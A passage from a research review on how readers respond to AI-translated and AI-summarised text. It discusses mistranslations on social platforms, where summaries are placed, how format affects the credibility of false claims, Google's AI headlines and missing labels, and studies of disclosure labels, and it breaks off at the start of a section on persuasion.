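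Participants often didn't ask about text that confused them. Robertson and Díaz counted 60 messages in which they ignored the confusing part, 21 in which they guessed and 20 in which they asked for clarification. A vague but relevant reply then convinced the sender that the message had been understood. Someone reading a translated post or review has no conversation partner to ask.

Robertson and Díaz report that people rarely believed they had understood a message when they had not. They may have missed some cases, because their interviews with participants who wrote in English focused on messages those participants had already marked as confusing. Most of these participants didn't know their partner's language, so they were the most likely to have missed an error. The participants were also role-playing, and a real parent would probably try harder to confirm that a nanny had understood about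 an allergy.

### Failures on Facebook, Instagram and X

Some translation failures on large platforms have made the news. In July 2025, Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada on Facebook and Instagram mourning the actress B. Saroja Devi. According to the BBC's *Meta apologises after auto-translated post declares India minister 'dead'*, Meta's automatic English translation suggested that he had died. Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem. The BBC checked the post the next day and found that the new translation wrongly described the actress as paying "his last respects".

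The first version began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday multilingual star, senior actress B." English readers could see that this sentence was faulty, but they couldn't tell from it who had died. The clearest part, the claim that Siddaramaiah had died, was false.

The translation was partly marked. According to Siddaramaiah, as reported by Gulf News in *Siddaramaiah 'passed way'*, Facebook often shows translations by default and offers the original under a "See original" option. Readers who notice that option can infer that the text is a translation. But his office told Meta in an email that many users "may not realise" they are reading an automated translation, as quoted by Orie in *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister's death*. The office had an obvious interest in the matter and offered no measurements, so this is only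 a reasonable guess.

A case on X in January 2026 is closer to a pure adequacy error. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, posted a greeting to the people of the Maldives in Dhivehi, their national language. NDTV's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"* reported that Grok's translation accused the Maldivian government of taking part in anti-India campaigns, which the post had never mentioned. The translation was mostly readable English, with some untranslated words at the start. Martindale and Carpuat had warned that neural translation systems can produce fluent text unrelated to the source when they lack training data. That may be what happened here, since Dhivehi has few speakers. Users complained that X showed the translation without a clear disclaimer and that readers could take it for Modi's own words.

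In April 2026, Grok translated an English announcement from the mobile game *Fate/Grand Order* into Japanese and replaced the name of the game's collaboration partner, *Witch on the Holy Night*, with *Puella Magi Madoka Magica*. Japanese followers quickly noticed, as Iikura-Gross reported in *That Time xAI's Grok AI Mistranslated Witch on the Holy Night as Madoka Magica*, and a corrected translation later appeared. They probably caught the error because they already knew about the game and its plans. Such knowledge can sometimes make up for not reading the source, but a casual reader wouldn't have had it.

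X puts a "Show original" option on translated posts, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). An attentive reader can tell from this that a post is a translation, but not whether the translation is good, because the same option appears on accurate and faulty translations.

We can't tell from these cases how often automatic translation fails. They became news because the authors were prominent or had knowledgeable followers, and because someone who could read the original compared the two versions. An equally bad translation of an ordinary person's post may never reach such a reader. Occasionally the consequences are much worse than embarrassment. Martindale and Carpuat cite a 2017 case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

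### Whether readers blame the software or the author

A notice that says only "translated" works at best like label A in the invented example. To identify bad translations, people who don't know the source language would need information about the particular translation, such as a warning about a doubtful passage or a translation back into the original language.

Knowing about the software could still change whom readers blame for an error. In one conversation that Robertson and Díaz studied, a tenant asked in Igbo when the landlord could get someone to fix the ceiling. The translation read "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling." The person playing the landlord was surprised by the tone but took it as the tenant's own, although he had earlier blamed the translator for words left in Igbo. In another conversation, the software mistranslated a simple question, and the recipient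 concluded that his partner was tired of talking to him. Participants knew that software was translating, but when a message was merely rude, they tended to forget this or weren't sure it was relevant.

The studies by Martindale and Carpuat, Xiao and colleagues, and Robertson and Díaz all made it obvious to participants that the text was machine-translated, so they can't show how people would read the same text without knowing. Robertson and Díaz cite a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues that varied what participants believed. People blamed their partner less for errors when they thought software was translating than when they thought the partner was writing in a second language. Translations have become more fluent since then, and Robertson and Díaz suspect that this makes people more likely to forget about the software and blame the author, even if they knew about it at the start.

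They therefore suggest making machine translation more visible in chat, but note that a visible notice reveals something about the writer's language abilities, which some people prefer to keep private because others may discriminate against them.

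## Deciding where a summary appears on the page

A translation on X replaces the original post, but a summary usually appears on the same page as its source, so designers can choose which one readers see first. Amazon and Google both put the summary at the top. This could give the summary extra influence through anchoring, in which the first information people see affects their later judgements.

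### Reading the summary before or after the reviews

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of order on 278 US adults, who imagined a friend had asked them to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags. Participants judged each product in three stages. They first saw its title, picture and description from Amazon, then either a summary of its reviews or four of the reviews, and finally whichever of these they hadn't yet seen. At each stage they rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see either the summary first or the reviews first for every product.

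To make the summaries comparable, the researchers took Amazon's own summary of each product and edited it by hand into a positive and a negative version covering the same features. The camera's autofocus, for example, was "fast" in one version and "slow" in the other. The reviews also came from Amazon, with the star ratings removed. A positive set had two five-star and two four-star reviews, and a negative set had two one-star and two two-star reviews. Each participant saw all four combinations of summary and reviews, so the two agreed for two products and conflicted for the other two.

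Wang and colleagues measured how far a summary moved people its own way, which they call directional influence:

directional influence = (rating after − rating before) × sign of the summary

The sign is +1 for a positive summary and −1 for a negative one. If a shopper rates the camera 4, reads the negative summary and lowers her rating to 2, the change is −2 and the directional influence is +2. If she raises her rating to 5 instead, the directional influence is −1 because she has moved against the summary.

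On average, summaries moved attitudes 0.64 points in their own direction, but this average hides large differences. For someone whose previous rating was average, the researchers' model of attitudes is:

directional influence = 0.387 − 0.232*V* + 0.503*F* − 0.362*VF*

*V* is the sign of the summary, and *F* is 1 if the summary came before the reviews and 0 if it came after them. For a negative summary that came first, *V* is −1 and *F* is 1, which gives 0.387 + 0.232 + 0.503 + 0.362, or about 1.48 points. The other cases are calculated the same way.

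| Directional influence on attitude | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Intention to buy followed the same pattern, from 1.35 points for a negative summary that came first to about 0.2 for a positive one that came second.

Order therefore mattered mainly for negative summaries. Putting the summary after the reviews reduced the effect of a negative summary by 0.87 points and that of a positive one by only 0.14. Amazon shows its summaries above the reviews, so this gives some support to sellers' complaint that the summaries present a few negative remarks as a theme.

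Part of the gap between negative and positive summaries may come from the rating scale. A shopper who gives a product 4 out of 5 after reading the seller's description can raise that rating by one point but lower it by three. The model adjusts for the previous rating, but it makes the same adjustment for both kinds of summary, so it can't remove this imbalance. The comparison of positions has a similar problem. When a negative summary came second, participants had just read negative reviews half of the time, so their ratings had less room to fall.

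The wording of the summaries suggests the opposite. For three of the four products, the negative summary still described some features as "mixed", while the positive summaries were favourable throughout. People reacted more strongly to the negative summaries even though these were often milder.

### Whether the order effect is anchoring

Reviews had about the same influence whether participants read them first or second. If anchoring were the whole explanation, reviews read second should have lost influence too. Perhaps a summary adds little for someone who has just read the reviews, while reviews add detail and personal experience to a summary.

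The researchers' hypothesis about anchoring also concerned final judgements, but they tested it using the changes in ratings straight after each source. Comparing final ratings between the two orders would have been more direct. Their figures suggest that people who read the summary first should end up closer to it, if reviews shift ratings equally in either position and the summary shifts them more when it comes first.

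When the summary and the reviews conflicted, the reviews influenced attitudes more. Conflict raised the directional influence of reviews on attitudes by 0.67 points, but that of summaries by only 0.08. When there was a conflict, 46% of attitude ratings stayed the same after the summary, compared with 23% after the reviews. These figures probably understate how strongly people respond to a disagreement, because about half of the ratings were given after the first source, before participants knew that the second would contradict it.

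Reviews can therefore correct much of the impression that a misleading summary leaves, if people read them. Everyone in the experiment had to read them, but a shopper on Amazon can stop at the summary, and then nothing offsets its initial effect.

Wang and colleagues suggest that platforms could place the summary after several reviews. But a summary is most useful to people who don't want to read the reviews, and they would have to scroll past some to reach it. The few reviews the site ranks highest would come first instead. Four reviews out of several thousand may be less representative than a good summary, and in their experiment reviews were influential wherever they appeared. Moving the summary down makes most sense where it is often wrong or one-sided.

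### Influence that readers do not recognise

After each product, participants ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. The average ranks were 1.33 for the reviews, 2.31 for the description and 2.36 for the summary, where 1 is the most helpful. Participants ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but Wang and colleagues report that the summary influenced them more than the reviews did in about 27 to 28%. The researchers cite this gap as evidence of "unrecognized reliance".

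The gap may be even larger. The paper also reports that in 28% of cases, people ranked the reviews higher although the summary had moved them more. That figure leaves out the cases in which people correctly ranked the summary higher. Based on the paper's other percentages, those make up another 10 or 11%, so the summary had more influence in a little over 38% of cases if all the percentages have the same base. The paper doesn't explain how it treated ties, which must have been common because people often left their ratings unchanged.

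However, a source can be helpful without changing a reader's rating. Suppose someone reads a negative summary, lowers her rating by two points, and then reads four reviews that agree with it. Her rating stays where it is, so the whole drop is attributed to the summary, although the reviews might have lowered it just as far if she had read them first. She could reasonably rank the reviews as more helpful because they convinced her that the summary was right.

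Participants also had some idea of what had influenced them. The higher they ranked a source, the more it tended to have changed their rating, although the correlations were weak (between 0.22 and 0.25 in size). The experiment is good evidence that summaries influence people who consider them less helpful than reviews, but weaker evidence that those people are mistaken about what influenced them, especially as the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

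If people underestimate how much summaries influence them, warnings that aim to lower trust in AI may do little, because these participants already preferred the reviews. Wang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, showing people afterwards which source had actually influenced them.

### The top or the middle of a search page

In the shopping experiment, participants had to rate the product after the first source before they could see the second. A search page shows everything together, and readers can skip around. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested placement in this setting. (This is a different team from the one that measured how often AI Overviews appear.)

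Researchers showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Four fifths of the participants also saw a summary of about 100 words by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page. It used only information from the headlines and snippets, so it could influence people only by selecting and repeating what was already there.

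Participants then rated, for example, how good, beneficial and wise it was to drink raw milk. The table gives their average attitude on a scale from 1 to 6, where higher scores are more favourable.

| Summary's emphasis | At the top | In the middle | No summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3.89 | 3.74 | 3.43 |
| Harms | 2.92 | 3.17 | 3.43 |

Across both positions, benefit summaries raised attitudes by 0.38 points and harm summaries lowered them by 0.40. Moving the summary from the middle to the top increased these effects by 0.15 points for benefits and 0.26 for harms. This increase was significant for harm summaries and for both kinds together, but not for benefit summaries alone.

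Xu, Dash and colleagues also give these effects as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains after excluding what other factors explain. It was .052 for having a summary and .004 for its placement. This thirteenfold gap exaggerates the difference in importance because the measure is based on squared differences. A summary at the top moved attitudes by about 0.5 scale points, and one in the middle by about 0.3. Moving a one-sided summary from the top to the middle would therefore remove roughly two fifths of its effect on attitudes, although this estimate is quite uncertain.

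Summaries also shifted what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but placement had no significant effect on either. The estimated effects of placement on intentions were 0.12 points for benefit summaries and 0.17 for harm summaries, both in the direction that anchoring predicts, so a small effect remains possible. The estimates for policy support were no more than about 0.1. The researchers suggest that placement matters less when people consider more consequential questions.

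Placement also made no significant difference to how useful or trustworthy people found the summary, though the researchers asked only participants who had noticed and read it. A higher position apparently didn't increase these readers' stated trust, even though it had more effect on attitudes across the whole experiment.

Placement has a much smaller effect here than it did for negative summaries in the shopping experiment. One likely reason is that a summary in the middle of the page still comes before about half of the results, while Wang and colleagues' participants read all four reviews before the summary when it came second. Participants in the search experiment also gave their ratings only after seeing the whole page, including four results that argued against the summary. Their ratings therefore better indicate how moving a summary would affect people who look through a page. The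 ratings that shoppers gave before seeing any reviews are more relevant to people who read only the summary.

Neither experiment fully resembles ordinary use. The search results weren't clickable, and participants hadn't chosen the topic. The summaries were also deliberately one-sided. A summary that gave both benefits and harms would push people less in either direction, so its position might matter less.

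### Summaries above comment threads

On social media, a summary at the top of a thread can change readers' impression of what other people think. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of AI summary in an experiment with 144 participants. One kind described the discussion in prose, and the other gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed. According to CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, the experiment used six simulated Reddit-style threads on political topics, some civil and some toxic, with comments written by OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Participants, who were from the US, saw the summary before the comments.

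The percentages made people conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did. The prose summaries made polarised threads seem more balanced than they were, and people changed their opinions less.

Suppose that 18 of 20 commenters oppose a new bike lane. An accurate prose summary might use one sentence for their worries about parking and another for the two supporters' arguments about safety. Readers wouldn't be able to tell that opponents outnumbered supporters nine to one. With a percentage, they would learn that first.

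Neither format is clearly better. Changing one's opinion less is no loss if the majority is wrong, and commenters may not represent anyone else. But a reader who thinks a lopsided thread is balanced has been misled about the source. Percentages could correct that error but also increase the pressure to conform. The summaries always came first, so the experiment didn't test whether putting them below the comments would weaken either effect.

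A summary may also influence what people write. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on simulated social media, in which people who saw AI summaries wrote comments that were closer in meaning to those summaries. Anchoring would predict this, and it is a change in behaviour, unlike most of the ratings above. But the summaries may only have drawn people's attention to a thread's main themes, without changing anyone's opinion.

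The summaries also improved the quality of comments, but people engaged less with the threads. Govers and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect on willingness to engage. The two results may be compatible, because people can be willing to join a discussion and still do less in it.

### What participants knew about the summaries' origin

These experiments varied whether a summary was present, where it appeared, which side it took or what format it had. None varied whether readers could tell the summary from human writing, so they can't show whether a summary at the top has more influence when it looks like ordinary content.

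In the shopping experiment, the summaries carried only Amazon's heading "Customers say", so participants may have had no sign at first that AI was involved. But the ranking question after each product referred to an "AI summary", so they had probably learned this by the second product. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." This knowledge could partly explain the preference for reviews, and participants might have relied more on an undisclosed summary when it conflicted with the reviews. Comparing the first product with the other three would give a rough indication, though participants would also have had more practice by the later products.

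An experiment at the University of California, San Diego, comes closer to varying the summary's origin. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reported that people were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of reviews than after reading a human-written one. However, a model and a person rarely emphasise the same points, so the difference could come from the summaries' content rather than their appearance.

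In the search experiment, the summary was labeled "AI Overview" in fairly small type. When asked afterwards whether the page had contained an AI summary, 387 of the 2,004 participants (19%) answered incorrectly. Some had seen a summary without realizing that AI wrote it, and others reported one that wasn't there. When Xu, Dash and colleagues excluded all 387, the effects of the summary's presence and placement barely changed. The summaries therefore influenced people who knew they had seen AI text. This result doesn't show whether the summaries had more influence on people who didn't realize it. Comparing the two groups directly would be hard to interpret, because people who miss a label may also have read the summary less carefully.

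## Deciding how closely AI text should resemble the content around it

Designers can match AI text to the content around it or set it apart, for instance with a tinted box or a different typeface. Researchers have shown people the same text in different formats, such as an encyclopedia page and a chat window. Looking like an ordinary article didn't make the text more believable, and in some cases it helped readers spot errors. These results don't support a simple version of the worry that readers will trust matching AI text as much as ordinary content, though the studies tested only part of that worry.

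### Accurate text

Format seems to matter little when a text is accurate and appears all at once. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) showed 606 English speakers four short texts, one each about Canada, the US Senate, malware and the Academy Awards. Each text had two versions: the opening of the Wikipedia article and an article that ChatGPT wrote from little more than the title. Each participant read two Wikipedia texts and two ChatGPT texts as still images. Regardless of source, all four appeared in the same format, which was a ChatGPT window, a Wikipedia page or plain text.

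The median rating for trustworthiness was 4.25 out of 5 in all three formats. Ratings of competence, clarity and engagement didn't differ significantly between formats either, and people took about the same time to read each one. With roughly 200 people per format, the study was probably large enough to detect a difference of 0.2 points in trustworthiness.

Huschens and colleagues conclude that people don't doubt ChatGPT's texts even when they know where the texts come from, but this goes further than their results. The researchers had checked the texts and found no major mistakes, so participants had little reason to doubt them in any format. Careful and careless readers should both find an accurate text credible, so a format could have made people less careful without changing their credibility ratings.

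People may trust text more when it appears gradually. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues gave 1,059 people in Germany accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some saw it unfold as a chat, with typing indicators, and others saw it all at once under headings. Those who saw the chat rated the source as more objective and trustworthy, and the information as more credible, although the researchers had expected the chat to make the source seem less objective. The ratings were higher whether the answers were attributed to a chatbot or a scientist, so beliefs about AI can't fully explain the effect.

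### Inaccurate text

Format made more difference when some of the information was false. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) ran an experiment in Polish with 405 participants. Each participant saw still images of four health texts, in the format of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Two of the texts were true, including one saying that vitamin C doesn't prevent infections. The other two promoted urine therapy and claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. The researchers kept content and length as similar as they could across formats. Participants rated each text's credibility from 1 to 5.

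| Format | True claims | False claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

Across all four texts, credibility averaged 2.82 in the chat format and 2.67 in the article format, which isn't a significant difference. True claims were about equally credible in both formats, but false claims were 0.39 points more credible in the chat, so discernment fell by almost half. A study that measured only overall credibility would have missed this, as in the invented example of labels A and B.

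The forum format had the highest ratings for false claims and the lowest discernment. Even there, participants rated false claims slightly below the midpoint of the scale on average, so they were closer to unsure than convinced.

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, found a similar pattern in two experiments with 1,222 UK participants in total. People read short answers to general questions on a Wikipedia page, watched a video of ChatGPT typing out the same answers, or heard them from Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The researchers planted errors in half of the answers, including contradictions that people could notice without knowing the subject. For example, one answer advised anyone who meets a wolf to make loud noises so that the wolf won't notice them.

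In both experiments, participants were worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones when they listened to Alexa than when they read the static page. The evidence about typed-out answers, which are closer to the AI text on a web page, is weaker. Discernment didn't differ significantly between typed-out answers and the static page in the first experiment (p = 0.212), but it was significantly lower for the typed-out answers in the second (p = 0.029). These results are compatible with a small effect in both experiments, but they don't fully justify the claim in the paper's summary that people detected inaccuracies better in static text than with either kind of agent.

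In the second experiment, removing brand names for half of the participants made no significant difference, so the reputations of Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa probably don't explain the effect of format. Participants' general opinions don't explain it either, because they said they trusted online encyclopedias more than chatbots or voice assistants but rated individual answers from chatbots and voice assistants as more credible. Asking people how much they trust AI may therefore reveal little about how they will respond to a particular AI text.

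The experiments also provide a little evidence about behaviour. About 7% of participants admitted looking up the facts online, and this share didn't differ significantly between formats. Anderl and colleagues excluded these participants from the analysis. With only 44 such people in one experiment and 50 in the other, a modest effect of format on checking could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Why the results differ

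Anderl and colleagues suggest that Huschens and colleagues found no difference because their still images made ChatGPT seem less conversational. The German study of unfolding chats gives this some support. But Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also used still images and found that format had a clear effect on false claims.

The accuracy of the texts is a simpler explanation. Huschens and colleagues used only accurate texts, and the Polish participants also found true claims about equally credible in every format. On this explanation, format mainly changes how people respond to errors, and the three sets of results agree reasonably well. Gradual typing might add a separate effect, which would explain why the German participants found even accurate information more credible when it appeared gradually.

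The size of the effect on errors is much less certain. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero recruited most of their participants through a university, and the final sample was 80% women, with an average age under 29. They also used only two false claims, and people might respond differently to others.

The formats also differed in several other ways. The article had a photograph and sharing buttons, the forum post had voting buttons and a username that suggested health expertise, and the ChatGPT conversation had no images. The username alone might explain much of the forum's advantage. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that fluent language and a conversational style can mask errors, but fluent wording can't explain much of the difference between formats if the texts were closely matched.

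The results also apply only to people who knew which format they were reading, a limitation that matters particularly for AI text that people don't recognise. The researchers excluded 49 people who couldn't correctly say whether they had seen an article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. This is a sensible way to remove inattentive participants, but it also removes anyone who read an AI conversation without realising what it was.

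Anderl and colleagues offer a possible reason why conversational formats make errors harder to spot. People usually assume that someone they are talking with is trying to tell the truth, and they may assume the same of a chatbot. Participants felt more as if they were interacting with an intelligent being when they watched ChatGPT type (3.72 on a 7-point scale in the first experiment) than when they read the static page (2.49). However, the researchers measured this feeling without varying it, so they can't tell whether it caused the difference in credibility. Pace could also play a role, because someone watching words appear may be less likely to reread a sentence than someone reading a finished page.

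### What resembling an article does

These results suggest that making AI text look different from ordinary content helps only if the different format also makes readers more critical. Readers found false health claims least credible in the article format, and they spotted planted errors most easily on an encyclopedia page. If a website moved an AI summary from an article layout into a chat panel, more readers would probably realise that AI wrote it, but they might also notice fewer of its mistakes.

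Perhaps people read articles more critically because they are used to judging them. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest something like this, though they didn't measure how people read. If they are right, readers can question a text without knowing that AI wrote it. The participants who saw the article format had no indication that AI was involved, and they were best at separating true claims from false.

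But this advantage may not extend to most errors in AI-transformed content. Participants could reject urine therapy using general knowledge, and they could see that loud noises wouldn't hide them from a wolf. Readers get no such clue from a fluent mistranslation or a summary that omits the main criticism of a product. For these errors, it matters most whether the format makes people more likely to open the original, which none of these experiments measured.

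The kind of ordinary content an AI text resembles also matters. The forum post and the article were equally ordinary, but false claims were 0.66 points more credible in the forum post. Amazon's review summaries appear among customers' reviews, and translations on X look like posts by the original author, so both are closer to a forum than to a news article. If people are less critical of what other users write, AI text that resembles user posts could be riskier than AI text that resembles an article. This inference is tentative because it rests on one experiment, and the forum post's expert-sounding username may have made its claims more credible.

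### The same answer with and without signs of AI

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) is the closest test of an AI summary that looks like ordinary content. Li and Aral collected nine of Google's AI-written search answers, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They showed them to 814 US adults as AI answers and told them that generative AI had created the text. They showed the same words to another 842 in the layout of Google's older featured snippets and told them that generative AI had not created the text. Neither version had links to sources.

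People trusted the snippet version slightly more, by 0.043 points on a 7-point scale, and were 0.141 points more willing to share it with a friend. Both differences are small, and the one for trust is doubtful. Each person rated nine answers, but Li and Aral calculated the standard errors as if these ratings were independent, which probably makes the estimates look more precise than they are. They also reanalysed their data by randomly reassigning people to groups, and trust in the snippet version was the only result whose significance level changed.

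Li and Aral attribute the lower trust in the AI version to people's belief that AI had produced it. But the two groups saw different layouts as well as different statements about origin, so the experiment can't separate the effect of disclosure from that of appearance. If both changes increased trust in the snippet, each effect must have been tiny. Alternatively, being told that no AI was involved might have raised trust while the familiar layout lowered it by encouraging people to read more critically.

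The group that saw snippets also spent less time on the answers. This could be because people examine a text less closely when it looks ordinary and they believe that AI wasn't involved. But people may also read a familiar format faster, or spend longer on AI answers out of curiosity. Li and Aral didn't compare accurate and inaccurate versions of the answers in these two groups, so they can't say whether the other group's extra time helped anyone notice a mistake.

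A third group in the experiment saw the AI answers with some statements highlighted in orange, meaning that Google had found conflicting content or no relevant content. Some answers also had green highlighting on statements that similar content supported. Compared with the plain AI answers, highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points, more than three times the difference between the AI and snippet versions. But the researchers had explained what the colours meant, so the highlighting warned participants about particular statements, and the result doesn't show what effect a tinted background would have.

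No one seems to have published an experiment on the central comparison, between an AI summary that looks like the content around it and the same summary made to stand out. Such an experiment would vary only the summary's box, colour, typeface or icon, and keep its wording, position and notice the same.

Such an experiment would be simple to design. All participants could see summaries headed "AI summary" above an article. Half would see the summary in the article's typeface and background, and the rest would see it in a different typeface and a tinted box. Some summaries would contain an error that readers could discover only by checking the article. Researchers could then compare the two groups' discernment, how many people checked the article, and how many acted on the error.

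An icon would need a separate test, because it can also disclose AI use. The experiment would need to be large, since Li and Aral compared more than 1,600 people and still got an uncertain result for trust.

### AI headlines and missing labels in Google's products

Companies are making these design choices without such evidence. In December 2025, for example, Google was testing AI-written headlines in Discover, a personalised feed of articles in its smartphone app. Ars Technica had published a headline warning readers not to expect a console-like price for Valve's Steam Machine, a gaming computer, and The Decoder reported that the feed changed it to "Steam Machine price revealed". Engadget's *Google Discover is testing AI-generated headlines and they aren't good* pointed out that Valve had not announced a price.

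These headlines very closely resemble ordinary headlines in format because they appear where readers expect the publisher's own. Google included the notice "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes", but according to 9to5Google, readers saw it only after tapping "See more", so in the feed the AI headline looked like the publisher's choice.

Even readers who found the notice couldn't tell from it whether AI had written the headline, the summary or both (MobileSyrup, 2025). Engadget's staff saw the same notice on items that combined a publisher's original headline with an AI summary. A reader who knew that AI was involved could therefore still blame the publisher for a headline AI had written, or suspect that AI had written the publisher's own headline.

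In January 2026, Google told The Verge that the AI headlines in Discover were now a "feature" and performed well for "user satisfaction", 9to5Google reported. Satisfaction is a poor test of whether a headline misleads, because readers who never open the article won't learn of the mistake. Columbia Journalism Review's *The identity crisis coming for news SEO* describes how Discover put the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" on a PCMag article that reported the opposite. Google says these are titles for "trending topics", but Columbia Journalism Review objects that they look like headlines and often link to only one story.

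Google also experimented with AI titles in its main search results. In March 2026, The Verge reported that one of its own headlines, which joked that Microsoft was renaming its Copilot assistant "in the most Microsoft way possible", had appeared in the results as "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google told Columbia Journalism Review that a language model had generated the title from the article's text and that Google had no plans to introduce the feature more widely. It added that its automated systems had generated titles and snippets for many years. Readers therefore already could not assume that a search result's title was the publisher's, but a language model can reword a headline more freely while keeping it plausible.

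News organisations have a stake in these disputes, so they publicise the worst rewrites. Their examples show that misleading headlines appear in place of the publisher's own, but not how often.

A later Discover design separates AI text more clearly from publishers' text. Tobitt (2026), in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic*, reported in June that Google appeared to be grouping related stories from different publishers under a prominent AI summary. Readers are less likely to mistake a summary above several publishers' stories for one publisher's words. But the summary's prominence could make people less likely to open the stories.

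Google's AI Overviews usually have a heading that identifies them. In *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews*, Schwartz (2026) reported on October 20 that some Overviews about films and television shows had no "AI Overview" label on desktop computers, though the feature still had its label on phones. The unlabelled Overviews resembled knowledge panels, the boxes of facts that Google has long shown beside or above search results. Schwartz suspected a bug because an earlier case of missing labels was one.

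Whatever the cause, desktop users lost the clearest sign that they were reading AI text, while the layout stayed familiar. For them, these Overviews were almost visually indistinguishable from ordinary content. Google could test the label's effect, though not the layout's, by comparing how often people clicked through to other pages with and without the label. The comparison would need to account for differences in how people search on phones and computers.

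Three days later, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google AI Overview Citation Cards With AI Summary Descriptions* that Google was testing or introducing AI-written descriptions on the cards that link to an Overview's sources. He saw them for some searches but not others. Brodie Clark, who first noticed the change, said the cards' wording didn't appear verbatim on the linked pages. Google seemed to be summarising whatever it considered most relevant to the search.

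Readers could easily mistake such a description for a quotation from the page because it appears next to the link. This matters more than ordinary resemblance in format because a doubtful reader would look to the cards for confirmation. Someone who compares the Overview with the card may only be comparing one AI summary with another. If both misrepresent the page in the same way, their agreement will make the mistake look well supported, and the reader will discover it only by opening the page.

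## Deciding whether to label: effects on trust, belief and judgement of accuracy

A disclosure label is a visible notice that AI produced or changed a text. It is a more direct signal than a tinted box or a different typeface, and researchers have tested it far more often. They have measured at least four things that a label might change:

- trust in the author, or how honest and competent readers think the person or organisation behind the text is
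- perceived accuracy, or how true they think the text is
- persuasion, or how far the text changes their opinion of its subject
- discernment, or how much more they believe accurate text than inaccurate text

These four don't always change together. Suppose the owner of a guest house has AI rewrite its description and says so. A traveller might think the owner is lazy but still believe there is parking and book a room. Her trust in the owner has fallen, but her belief in the text and her decision haven't changed. Her reaction also doesn't show whether she would have noticed if the AI had invented the parking. Persuasion is the closest of the four to reliance, but many experiments measure only trust or perceived accuracy.

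### Perceived accuracy

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested labels on what this report calls transformed text. They gave ChatGPT the full text of 16 news stories, half of them true and half false, and had it write a new headline and opening sentence for each. In their first experiment, 1,976 Americans saw either the original or the ChatGPT version of each headline, laid out like a Facebook post. Half of the participants rated the headlines' accuracy from 1 to 6, and the others rated how likely they would be to share them.

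People rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.21 points less accurate when the headlines were labelled as AI-generated. The drop was similar for true and false headlines. Putting the same label on human-written headlines lowered their accuracy ratings by about as much. The label's effect on people's willingness to share ChatGPT's headlines was smaller and not statistically significant.

Without labels, people rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the originals. The label therefore roughly cancelled the advantage that ChatGPT's wording gave the stories. The stories probably didn't deserve this advantage, since half of them were false.

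A second experiment, with 3,003 people in the US and the UK, examined why the label lowers ratings. Some participants first read a definition of "AI-generated". When the term was defined to mean that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered ratings by 0.08 points, about as much as when participants read no definition (0.10). When it was defined to mean that AI had only written a first draft, or had only improved the clarity and style, the label had no significant effect. Altay and Gilardi conclude that people who see an unexplained label assume full automation.

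That assumption was wrong for these headlines, because ChatGPT had written them from existing articles. Readers probably rated them lower partly because the label made transformed text sound like generated text. However, participants who read a definition also had to answer a question about it and then saw it again, which is far more explanation than a real feed could provide.

Most such experiments recruit volunteers from online panels. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) used a random sample of 3,861 British adults, so their estimate is a better guide to the general population. Participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a sentence saying ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on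 a 5-point scale and were slightly less interested in learning more about the policy.

Half of the participants had first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI and its use in news. The researchers expected the explanation to make the label more damaging, but it made the label less damaging. Their figures imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who hadn't read the explanation and by about 0.08 among those who had. They ran the experiment in mid-2024, when roughly half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The label's effect may well be smaller now that AI is more familiar.

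Altay and Gilardi cite work by Toff and Simon in which readers trusted news articles less when they had an AI label, but didn't consider them less accurate or less fair.

### Persuasion

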